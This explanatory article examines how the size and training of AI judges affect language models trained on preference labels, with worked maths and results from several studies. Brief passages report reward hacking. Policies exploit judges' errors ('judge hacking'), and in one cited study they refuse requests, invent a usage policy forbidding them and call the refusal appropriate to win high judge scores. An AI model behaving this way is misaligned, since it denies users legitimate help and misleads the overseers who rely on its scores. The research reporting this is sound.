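# How the size of an AI judge affects the quality of preference-trained language models

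## How does a judge's label shape the trained model?

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers add preference training because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly, and they use preferences for other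 tasks.

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, the judge, to make the comparisons. Judges range from about a hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to hundreds of billions, and a large judge costs far more to run than a small one of the same generation. Whether a larger judge leads to a better trained model depends on what happens to its labels after it produces them.

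### From a label to a policy

Training starts from preference pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on model responses. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. In the usual notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other (the loser). The label records only which response won, so it would be the same whether the annotator knew the right name or just liked the longer, more careful reply.

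Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a pile of such labels into a trained model, the policy, by way of a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

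$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores have meaning only relative to each other. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as a loss to minimize:

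$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(g_\phi)\big], \qquad g_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labeled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, $g_\phi$ is the winner's score minus the loser's score on a given pair, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser.

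Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

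where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and so measures how far the policy has moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could drift to outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in its training, where its scores mean little.

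Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to one prompt. So it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

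$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as the policy's implicit reward for that response. Any model trained with DPO can therefore serve as a judge by using the log-ratio to score responses.

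### One pair, with the label right and with the label wrong

Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has moved in the right direction on a pair of responses. For the better response, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is +1, so the policy now gives it about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does. For the worse response, the log-ratio is −1, so its probability has fallen to about 37 percent of the reference value.

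If the judge marks the better response as the winner, the term inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.2$. Since $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$, the loss is $-\log 0.55 \approx 0.60$. If the judge marks the worse response instead, the two log-ratios swap, the term becomes $-0.2$, and the loss is $-\log 0.45 \approx 0.80$. Before training, the policy has a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

The update that follows matters more than the loss. A DPO update raises the log-probability of the response labeled the winner and lowers that of the other, so the flipped label pushes the policy in exactly the opposite direction. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is weighted by $\sigma$ of the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's, which grows when the policy's current ordering contradicts the label. In this example the flipped label therefore pushes harder, with a weight of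 0.55 compared with 0.45 for the correct label. The weighting is meant to correct a policy that has a pair backwards, but it also grows when the policy has the pair right and the judge is mistaken.

Training averages over thousands of pairs, which reduces this effect. Suppose a judge labels many pairs like this one and gets 80 percent of them right. The net push is $0.80 \times 0.45 - 0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.25$ in the right direction. At 60 percent, it is still in the right direction but only 0.05. This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A judge that consistently marks longer answers as better will train a policy to write longer answers, however many pairs it labels.

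### Prompted and fine-tuned judges

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the RLHF procedure but uses a model instead of human annotators. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a prompted judge, which is a general-purpose model given instructions but not trained for the task. Their prompt describes the job, sometimes gives worked examples, presents the text with two candidate responses, and ends where the answer should begin. They then read the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2". These form a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which keeps some of the judge's uncertainty that a single choice would lose. The order of the candidates can sway a judge, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

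A fine-tuned judge first learns from existing preference labels, so it still needs some human labels, but fewer. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) split a human-labeled dataset in two and trained a small model on one part with DPO. They hid the human labels on the other part and used the small model to compute the implicit reward of both responses, labeling the one with the higher reward as the winner. They then trained a new policy on those labels.

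Training can greatly improve how well a judge of a fixed size matches reference labels. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter judge on pairs of short stories, using reference labels from a larger model rather than from people. The judge matched those labels on 60.0 percent of pairs off the shelf and on 83.2 percent after their best training recipe. An experiment that compares a small fine-tuned judge with a large prompted one therefore varies both size and training, so its result alone cannot show the effect of size.

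### Labels made once and labels made throughout

In ordinary DPO, the judge labels all the response pairs before the policy's training begins. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that developers usually collect the pairs ahead of time and never update them, and that the responses often come from a different model. With this fixed-data training, the policy may end up writing quite differently from anything in the pairs, and the judge never labels those new responses.

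In judge-in-the-loop training, the judge labels new responses throughout training. At each step of the method proposed by Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the judge marks one as better, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The loss formula stays the same, but the data change as the policy changes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model, describes using this method, online DPO, with a 27-billion-parameter judge, which the developers chose over an older 235-billion-parameter one for both accuracy and cost.

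RLAIF with a reward model falls between these. The judge labels a fixed set of data once, but the reward model trained on those labels scores new responses until training ends. Lee and colleagues note that the reward model can go stale as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. They also tested a direct variant without a reward model, in which the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

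The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on when it gives its labels. With fixed data, its mistakes affect the pairs it mislabeled. A policy that trains against a live judge or reward model can find a kind of response that the judge or model wrongly favors, and produce more and more of it. This is called overoptimization. In the mathematics experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), judges accepted a growing share of a policy's answers while the share of correct ones stayed flat or fell.

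### Measuring the labels and measuring the policy

Researchers measure the quality of a judge's labels by agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response as human annotators. A soft label of 0.6 to 0.4 counts as a full vote for the first response. Random choice would give 50 percent agreement, and 100 percent is not a sensible target because people disagree with each other. For the summarization data that Lee and colleagues used, an earlier estimate put agreement between humans at 73 to 77 percent. The judge is also sometimes right when it disagrees with the human label. Tao and Li found that in nearly half of such disagreements, their small judge had chosen the better response by their measures. Agreement also treats a mistake on a near-tie the same as a serious error, and it is measured on test-set responses, which may be very different from what the policy writes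 later.

Agreement with human preferences can even rank two sets of labels in the wrong order, depending on whether it is measured on the labels themselves or on the reward model trained on them. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of prompting one judge to compare summaries. The labels from the more elaborate prompt agreed with people more often (78.0 against 76.1 percent) and produced the better policy, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2 against 77.9 percent).

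The most direct measure of the policy itself is the human win rate. Annotators compare two policies' responses to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of cases in which they prefer the first policy's response; 50 percent means no difference. When many responses are equally safe and ranking them would be arbitrary, Lee and colleagues instead use a harmless rate, the share of responses that evaluators rate as harmless when judging them one at a time. The best-documented weakness of human preference is that it tends to favor longer responses. Annotators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of its supervised starting point 71 percent of the time, but the summaries were also about a quarter longer, and a statistical correction for length lowered the figure to 59 percent. Small samples also make win rates imprecise. On 100 prompts, sampling error alone can move a win rate by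 about ten points in either direction.

Human evaluation is expensive, so much of the research on judge size relies on a gold evaluator, a separate model whose verdicts are treated as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, then graded the policies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) justifies making the gold model much larger than the models under test on the grounds that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture fully, and the gap in size imitates that shortfall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

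A gold score measures how highly the gold evaluator rates a policy, and how well that reflects people's preferences varies from case to case. Raychev and colleagues built their evaluator by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes deciding the winner of each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, but people had written those stories, and the evaluator was later used to grade stories by policies in training. In one run, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point opened with the same line. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that their policies earned high marks from a 120-billion-parameter gold judge with answers no user would want. The policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then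 declared the refusal appropriate.

The case for a large judge thus depends on two assumptions, either of which may hold only weakly: that larger judges label more accurately, and that more accurate labels train a better policy. Larger judges do tend to agree more with people, but fine-tuning can change a judge's accuracy by more than twenty points with no change in size. More accurate labels should train a better policy, but the effect also depends on the type of error, since random errors partly cancel out and systematic ones do not. During training, the policy can also begin to produce responses unlike those used to measure the judge's accuracy.

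## How much does agreement with human preferences rise with judge size?

Larger prompted judges agree with people more often, and agreement rises most among the smaller sizes. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model choose between two summaries of each Reddit post, then compared the choices with those of human annotators.

| PaLM 2 judge | Agreement with annotators | Same position chosen after a swap | Position favored in those cases |
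|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 62.7% | 56% | second (99%) |
| S | 73.8% | 21% | second (91%) |
| L | 78.0% | 18% | first (94%) |

The last two columns measure position bias, the tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Agreement rises by 15 points from the smallest judge to the largest, and 11 of those points come in the step from XS to S. Lee and colleagues name the sizes but don't give parameter counts, so we can't calculate from these figures how much agreement rises when a judge doubles in size.

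### The human ceiling

The judge's 78 percent agreement with human preferences is slightly higher than the 73 to 77 percent agreement between human annotators, but the comparison favors the judge because it was tested on easier pairs. Lee and colleagues tested it on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and kept only those where the annotator had expressed high confidence. The human estimate covers the whole dataset, including close calls.

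A judge could match human labels more than 77 percent of the time. Suppose annotators are equally reliable on every pair, and each picks the response that most people would favor with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both pick that response or both pick the other, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 75 percent of the time, $p$ is about 0.85, and a judge that always chose the majority's favorite would match about 85 percent of individual labels. If instead half the pairs are toss-ups and people are unanimous on the other half, annotators still agree 75 percent of the time, but no judge can expect to match more than 75 percent of labels. The real ceiling lies between these cases, and dropping the doubtful pairs raises it.

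### Position bias

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position twice, and so a different summary each time. PaLM 2 XS did this on 56 percent of pairs, which would not prove a bias on its own, because a judge that answered at random would do it on half. But random answers would split those cases evenly between first and second, and PaLM 2 XS chose the second position in 99 percent of them.

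Averaging the two runs corrects for a constant bias toward one position. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for summary A based on content alone, in log-odds, and let $b$ be the log-odds added for being in second position. The judge gives A a probability of $\sigma(q+b)$ when A comes second and $\sigma(q-b)$ when it comes first. For any $b$, the average of the two exceeds one half exactly when $q$ is positive, so the label goes to the summary the judge prefers on content.

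However, the correction does not restore the strength of the preference. With $q = 0.2$ and no bias, A gets a probability of 0.55. With a strong bias of $b = 3$, the two runs give 0.96 and 0.06, which average to 0.51. This is so close to 0.5 that a small difference in bias between the two runs can flip the label. The bias may differ, for example, because the judge writes a new explanation for each order.

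The 62.7 percent for PaLM 2 XS already includes this correction, since Lee and colleagues averaged both orders for every pair. They suggest that position bias still explains part of the deficit. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose the averaged label is right only half the time on pairs where the two runs conflict. To match their overall scores, XS must then be right on about 79 percent of the remaining pairs and L on about 84 percent, a gap of 5 points instead of the overall 15. This estimate is probably too generous to XS, because averaging should give the right label on more than half of the conflicting pairs, and the pairs XS judges consistently are likely to be easier.

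Small judges of the current generation have the same weakness. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 models which of two responses had more of a single quality, such as clarity or detail. The two smallest, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, chose the second response about 80 percent of the time. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that among judges that write out a verdict, larger ones relied less on superficial cues in general, while judges that output a numerical score were about equally sensitive to them at every size.

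### Judges fine-tuned on human labels

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found a much flatter curve. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on part of the human labels in three preference datasets and tested them on the rest. Average agreement rose 3.2 percentage points over a fourteenfold increase in size, from 62.5 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 63.9 at 1.5 billion, 64.5 at 3 billion and 65.7 at 7 billion.

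They replaced the model's output layer with one that produces a single number and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, as is done for reward models. Such a judge scores each response separately, so it has no position bias. Training method also mattered more than size. Across two small judges, this method averaged 64.8 percent agreement, compared with 54.9 percent for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the procedure Tao and Li had used.

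### Why the two curves differ

The two experiments differ in training, data and model family. The effect of training is the easiest to isolate, because Cao and colleagues tested prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same models on the same 11,765 pairs. About two thirds of those pairs have human labels, and the rest have labels from other models or benchmarks.

| Qwen3.5 judge | Prompted | Fine-tuned on 35,156 pairs |
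|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% | |
| 2B | 59.3% | |
| 4B | 63.8% | 72.9% |
| 9B | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| 27B | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 122B | 69.0% | |
| 397B | 69.1% | |

Fine-tuning on 35,156 training pairs cut the gap between the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter judges from 7.0 points to 2.7. With 4,352 pairs, the gap was still 5.3 points. The full set also raised the 4-billion-parameter judge to the level of the best prompted model in the study, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which scored 72.7 percent. However, one larger model, the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, gained only 1.6 points from the full set. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning once.

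Similarly, Lee and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 XS reward model on human labels, and it matched 79.3 percent of held-out human preferences between summaries. A prompted model of the same size matched 62.7 percent, and even prompted PaLM 2 L matched only 78.0 percent. The two sets of test pairs may not be equally hard, but a gap of more than 16 points between models of the same size is too large to be explained by that alone.

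Training helps partly by giving a model a better way to read out what it already represents. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen3 models could judge whether a response met a given criterion, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. When the judges wrote out a verdict, weighted accuracy rose from 37.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 88.8 percent at 8 billion. When the researchers instead trained a simple linear classifier on the unchanged models' internal activations, accuracy ranged from 80.2 to 91.4 percent. Most of the small model's deficit therefore came from turning its internal representation into a written verdict. However, the task was narrower than choosing between two open-ended answers, and it did not involve human preferences.

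Noisy human labels also flatten a curve. If annotators are equally reliable on every pair, as in the first case above, a judge that picks the majority's favorite on a share $a$ of pairs will match individual labels on a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2p-1)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.85$, a real improvement of ten points appears as seven. Noise alone could not shrink a 15-point rise to 3, because that would take a $p$ of about 0.6. No judge could then expect to match more than about 60 percent of labels, and all four Qwen2.5 judges averaged more than that. They also leveled off well below what others have reached, scoring more than fifteen points lower than the reward model of Lee and colleagues on summaries from the same source. Something other than the human ceiling limited their agreement, and neither paper shows what.

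The effect of judge size also depends on the kind of judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Qwen2.5 models that were likewise trained as judges, but of scientific papers. Their accuracy rose from 61.9 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 76.6 percent at 7 billion and 81.5 percent at 32 billion. The gain from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters was almost 15 points, whereas Afzali and colleagues found less than 2. So accuracy can rise steeply with size even among fine-tuned Qwen2.5 judges. Judging research probably draws on knowledge that small models lack and that a modest amount of training cannot supply.

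The gain from a larger judge can depend on the model family, even when the training data stay the same. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a series of reward models by fine-tuning Qwen3 and Llama models on the same 26 million preference pairs. On JudgeBench, a test of a few hundred difficult pairs, the Qwen3 versions improved from 67.5 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 73.3 percent at 8 billion, and the Llama versions improved from 65.0 percent at 1 billion to 80.0 percent at 8 billion.

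Of the possible causes, fine-tuning is the one that controlled comparisons show makes agreement rise less steeply with judge size. Data and model family can each make the rise steeper or flatter, but no experiment has given PaLM 2 and Qwen2.5 judges the same training on the same pairs, so nobody can say how much each contributed here.

### Current judges and reasoning before the verdict

Among the prompted Qwen3.5 judges, accuracy stops rising at 27 billion parameters. However, the 122-billion and 397-billion models are mixtures of experts that use only 10 and 17 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure they are smaller than the 27-billion model. Cao and colleagues also used the 27-billion judge to screen the pairs, which may have favored it. Two other choices affect how to read the smallest judges' scores. The researchers asked for each overall verdict in one order only, so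 they did not correct for position bias, and they counted unreadable answers as errors, which is how the smallest judge could score below 50 percent.

A newer judge can match or beat a much larger, older one. *Apertus 1.5* compared judges on JudgeBench and on RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and prompts with several equally good answers. Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0 percent on JudgeBench, while the older Qwen3, with 235 billion, scored 77.5. On RewardBench 2 they scored about the same (76.5 and 76.1 percent). Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active, also beat Qwen3 on JudgeBench but scored more than 10 points lower on RewardBench 2, mainly because it did badly on the prompts with several equally good answers.

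Many recent models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three Qwen3 judges on the original RewardBench with this mode off and on, presenting every pair in both orders. These are simple averages of the benchmark's four categories:

| Qwen3 judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
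|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| 1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| 4B | 79.1% | 89.7% |

Reasoning added about ten points at every size, so the gaps between sizes stayed about the same. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning came within about a point of the 4-billion judge without it. Reasoning also reduced position bias. With it, the 4-billion judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 91 percent of pairs, up from 83 percent. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge scored below 50 percent on safety and on the harder chat questions.

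Other results suggest that smaller judges do gain more from reasoning, at least on some tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured whether judges gave consistent verdicts, without reference to human labels. When the researchers removed the explanation before the verdict, weaker models often became much less consistent on hard cases, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. They found that choosing the better mode for each pair, with or without reasoning, added less accuracy at larger sizes, because the larger judges were already more accurate without reasoning. Accuracy still rose with size when they trained a router to turn reasoning on only where it was likely to help,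 averaging 72.2 percent across the three benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters, 85.8 at 4 billion and 90.0 at 8 billion.

These gains may not carry over to human preferences. Many of the benchmark questions have a correct answer that a judge can work out, but there is less to work out when people simply like one summary better than another. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, with small or even negative effects on safety and knowledge questions. When Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 L to explain its thinking before it compared two summaries, agreement with annotators rose by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on the prompt. A current judge might gain more, because PaLM 2 predates models trained specifically to reason.

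## Can a judge of 125 million parameters replace human labels?

Tao and Li used OPT-125M, a 2022 model from Meta with 125 million parameters, as a judge. It is a quarter the size of the smallest Qwen2.5 judge above. Policies trained on its labels scored about as well as policies trained on human labels for the same pairs, and usually slightly better. The results support rough equality on one dataset of conversations, but the slight advantage could easily be chance. A later replication on summarization found that human labels worked better.

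### The experiment

The conversations came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers compared two chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. After removing long samples, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs, which they split in half.

They used the first half, with its human labels, to turn OPT-125M into a judge. The model first learned to imitate the responses that people had preferred, then went through DPO on the full pairs. Its implicit reward then decided the labels for the second half:

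$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the judge after DPO and $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model after the imitation stage alone. The score depends on how much DPO raised a response's probability, so a bland response doesn't score higher just because it was already likely. The judge's choices matched the original human labels, which it never saw, on 60.6 percent of pairs.

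A larger model then went through the same two stages on the second half, first imitating the responses the judge had picked and then training with DPO on the judge's labels. For comparison, another model of the same size trained on the same pairs with the original human labels. The gold evaluator was a reward model built on Mistral-7B.

| Policy | Gold reward, judge's labels | Gold reward, human labels |
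|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The scale has no natural unit, but other results show how small the 0.21 difference between the two sources of labels is. OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before this training, and training on either set of labels roughly doubled its score. Using the 2.7-billion-parameter policy instead of the 1.3-billion one added about 0.75 with either set.

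Tao and Li repeated the procedure on summaries of Reddit posts with a different gold model, and the judge's labels again did better than human labels. OPT-1.3B scored 3.29 with the judge's labels and 2.71 with human labels, while OPT-13B scored 4.42 and 4.17. The two sizes in between also scored higher with the judge's labels.

Two other small judges gave less uniform results. Labels from Pythia-160M produced scores of 4.87 for OPT-1.3B and 8.01 for Mistral-7B, slightly above those from OPT-125M. Labels from GPT-Neo-125M produced scores of 4.55 and 7.27, just below the human-label score for OPT and just above it for Mistral. Replacing OPT-125M with GPT-Neo-125M, a judge of the same size, therefore lowered the Mistral policy's score by 0.63, almost as much as the 0.71 difference between using OPT-125M's labels and human labels.

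### Is the advantage larger than chance?

Policies trained on the judge's labels won all seven comparisons in the table, but those labels all came from one judge, trained on one random half of the data. A lucky split would have helped all seven policies. Tao and Li therefore repeated the OPT-1.3B comparison with five other splits. The average gold reward was 4.81 with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human labels, and they report "variances" of 0.12 and 0.14.

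Whether the gap of 0.14 means anything depends on whether those two figures really are variances. If they are, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

and the gap is only 0.6 standard errors. If they are standard deviations, which papers sometimes call variances, they have to be squared first:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2 + 0.14^2}{5}} \approx 0.08$$

The gap is then 1.7 standard errors, still below the 2.3 a conventional test requires with five runs on each side. A paired test comparing the two policies on each split might be more sensitive, but it would require the individual scores.

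The same calculation shows how well the data support the claim that human labels and the judge's labels work equally well. On the first reading, the 95 percent interval runs from an advantage of 0.39 for human labels to an advantage of 0.67 for the judge's, so human labels could still be better by about a sixth of the gain from training. On the second reading, the largest plausible advantage for human labels is 0.05.

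Another experiment suggests the scores vary a good deal between runs. Tao and Li changed the share of pairs that kept their human labels for training the judge, which also changed how many pairs were left to train the policy.

| Share used to train the judge | Pairs left for the policy | Judge's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 1/4 | 75,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
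| 1/8 | 87,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/16 | 93,750 | 4.31 | 4.37 |

The policies in the last column trained on increasing numbers of human-labeled pairs, without a judge. Their scores rose gradually, as expected, until the final row, where adding 6,250 pairs came with a drop of 0.37. More data of the same kind should not lower the score, so the drop most likely reflects variation between runs. It is larger than the gap of 0.21 in the main comparison.

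Tao and Li also had GPT-4 rate the responses of five pairs of policies on 100 test prompts, and the win rates were all near 50 percent. This rules out a large difference but not a moderate one. With 100 prompts, a test at the usual significance level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the better policy's true win rate is about 64 percent. Having the same chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent would take nearly 800 prompts. Ties lower these numbers somewhat. Five similar results are also stronger evidence than one, though not five times as strong if they share the same prompts.

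### The human labels behind the judge

In the main experiment, the judge learned its preferences from 50,000 human labels, exactly as many as the comparison policy used, so using the judge did not reduce the human labeling needed. The result shows that a judge trained on half of a dataset can label the other half about as usefully as the original annotators did.

Tao and Li present the method as a way to extend human labels rather than replace them. Anyone can produce unlabeled pairs in bulk by sending the same prompt to several models, and a trained judge can label as many as needed. The bottom row of the last table shows a test of this idea, in which a judge trained on about 6,250 human labels labeled the other 93,750 pairs. The resulting policy scored 4.31, close to the 4.37 for human labels on the same pairs. But 4.37 is the oddly low score, and the policy was well behind the 4.74 that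 human labels achieved with slightly fewer pairs. The experiment therefore leaves open how much quality is lost when human labels are that scarce.

A developer with only a few thousand labels could also skip the judge and train the policy on them directly. Afzali and colleagues tested this on the same conversations, and it did worse than using a judge at every split they tried. Unlike the original, however, their version of the judge method gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 based on how far apart the judge scores the two responses, so doubtful labels count for little.

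### The yardstick and the noise in human labels

One objection is that every score so far comes from a model. Tao and Li respond by repeating the evaluation with two other gold reward models. One, also built on Mistral-7B, gave higher scores to policies trained on the judge's labels at all four OPT sizes, by 0.59 to 0.96 points on its own scale. The other, built on DeBERTa, scored human labels slightly higher for OPT-1.3B (0.31 against 0.30) and the judge's labels slightly higher for the larger policies.

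Agreement among reward models cannot fully establish whether a small judge can replace human labels, because the models may share a bias. A human label reflects one person's taste and attention on one occasion. A small judge cannot learn thousands of individual quirks, so it learns the patterns that recur across many pairs, and a reward model trained on preference data learns similar ones. A policy trained on the judge's labels could therefore score well with the gold evaluator because the judge and the evaluator simplify human preferences in the same way. It could also score well because it is a better policy, since the judge has averaged out the annotators' mistakes. Human ratings of the final responses could distinguish these explanations, but Tao and Li used GPT-4 instead.

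The annotators probably made some mistakes. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One response suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other only asks whether the user means the most nutrients. The annotator preferred the question, while the judge preferred the answer, which the gold model also scored much higher. Tao and Li think such cases partly explain their result, since human labels are imperfect too.

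Results from larger models also suggest that these labels are hard to predict. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on human labels from several datasets. The model matched 72.6 percent of held-out labels on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 79.3 percent on HelpSteer3, where several annotators graded each pair, even though HelpSteer3 had less than a sixth as many training pairs. Some of the difference may come from how far apart the responses are in quality, but noisier labels in Anthropic's data would also lower the match rate.

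Noise in the human labels helps explain why such a small judge could match them. Matching single judgments by crowd workers is easier than matching careful annotation by several people, so this result does not imply that the judge could also match careful annotation.

### Newer policies and longer training

The OPT models date from 2022, and Tao and Li trained their policies lightly. They ran DPO for one pass over the data and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small set of added weights. A policy that changes little in training has little opportunity to learn a judge's mistakes. Tao and Li partly address these limits with the three newer 7-billion-parameter policies in the first table and with runs at five values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The judge's labels scored higher at all five values, including the one with the weakest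 penalty.

Afzali and colleagues provide a stricter test because they reran the method as a baseline for their own. They trained OPT-125M on 30 percent of the human labels instead of half, and trained the policy for five epochs, also with LoRA. They measured the share of prompts on which a gold reward model scored the trained policy's response above that of the supervised model it started from, so 50 percent means preference training made no improvement.

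| Policy | Conversations, judge's labels | Conversations, human labels | Summaries, judge's labels | Summaries, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 66.7% | 71.5% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
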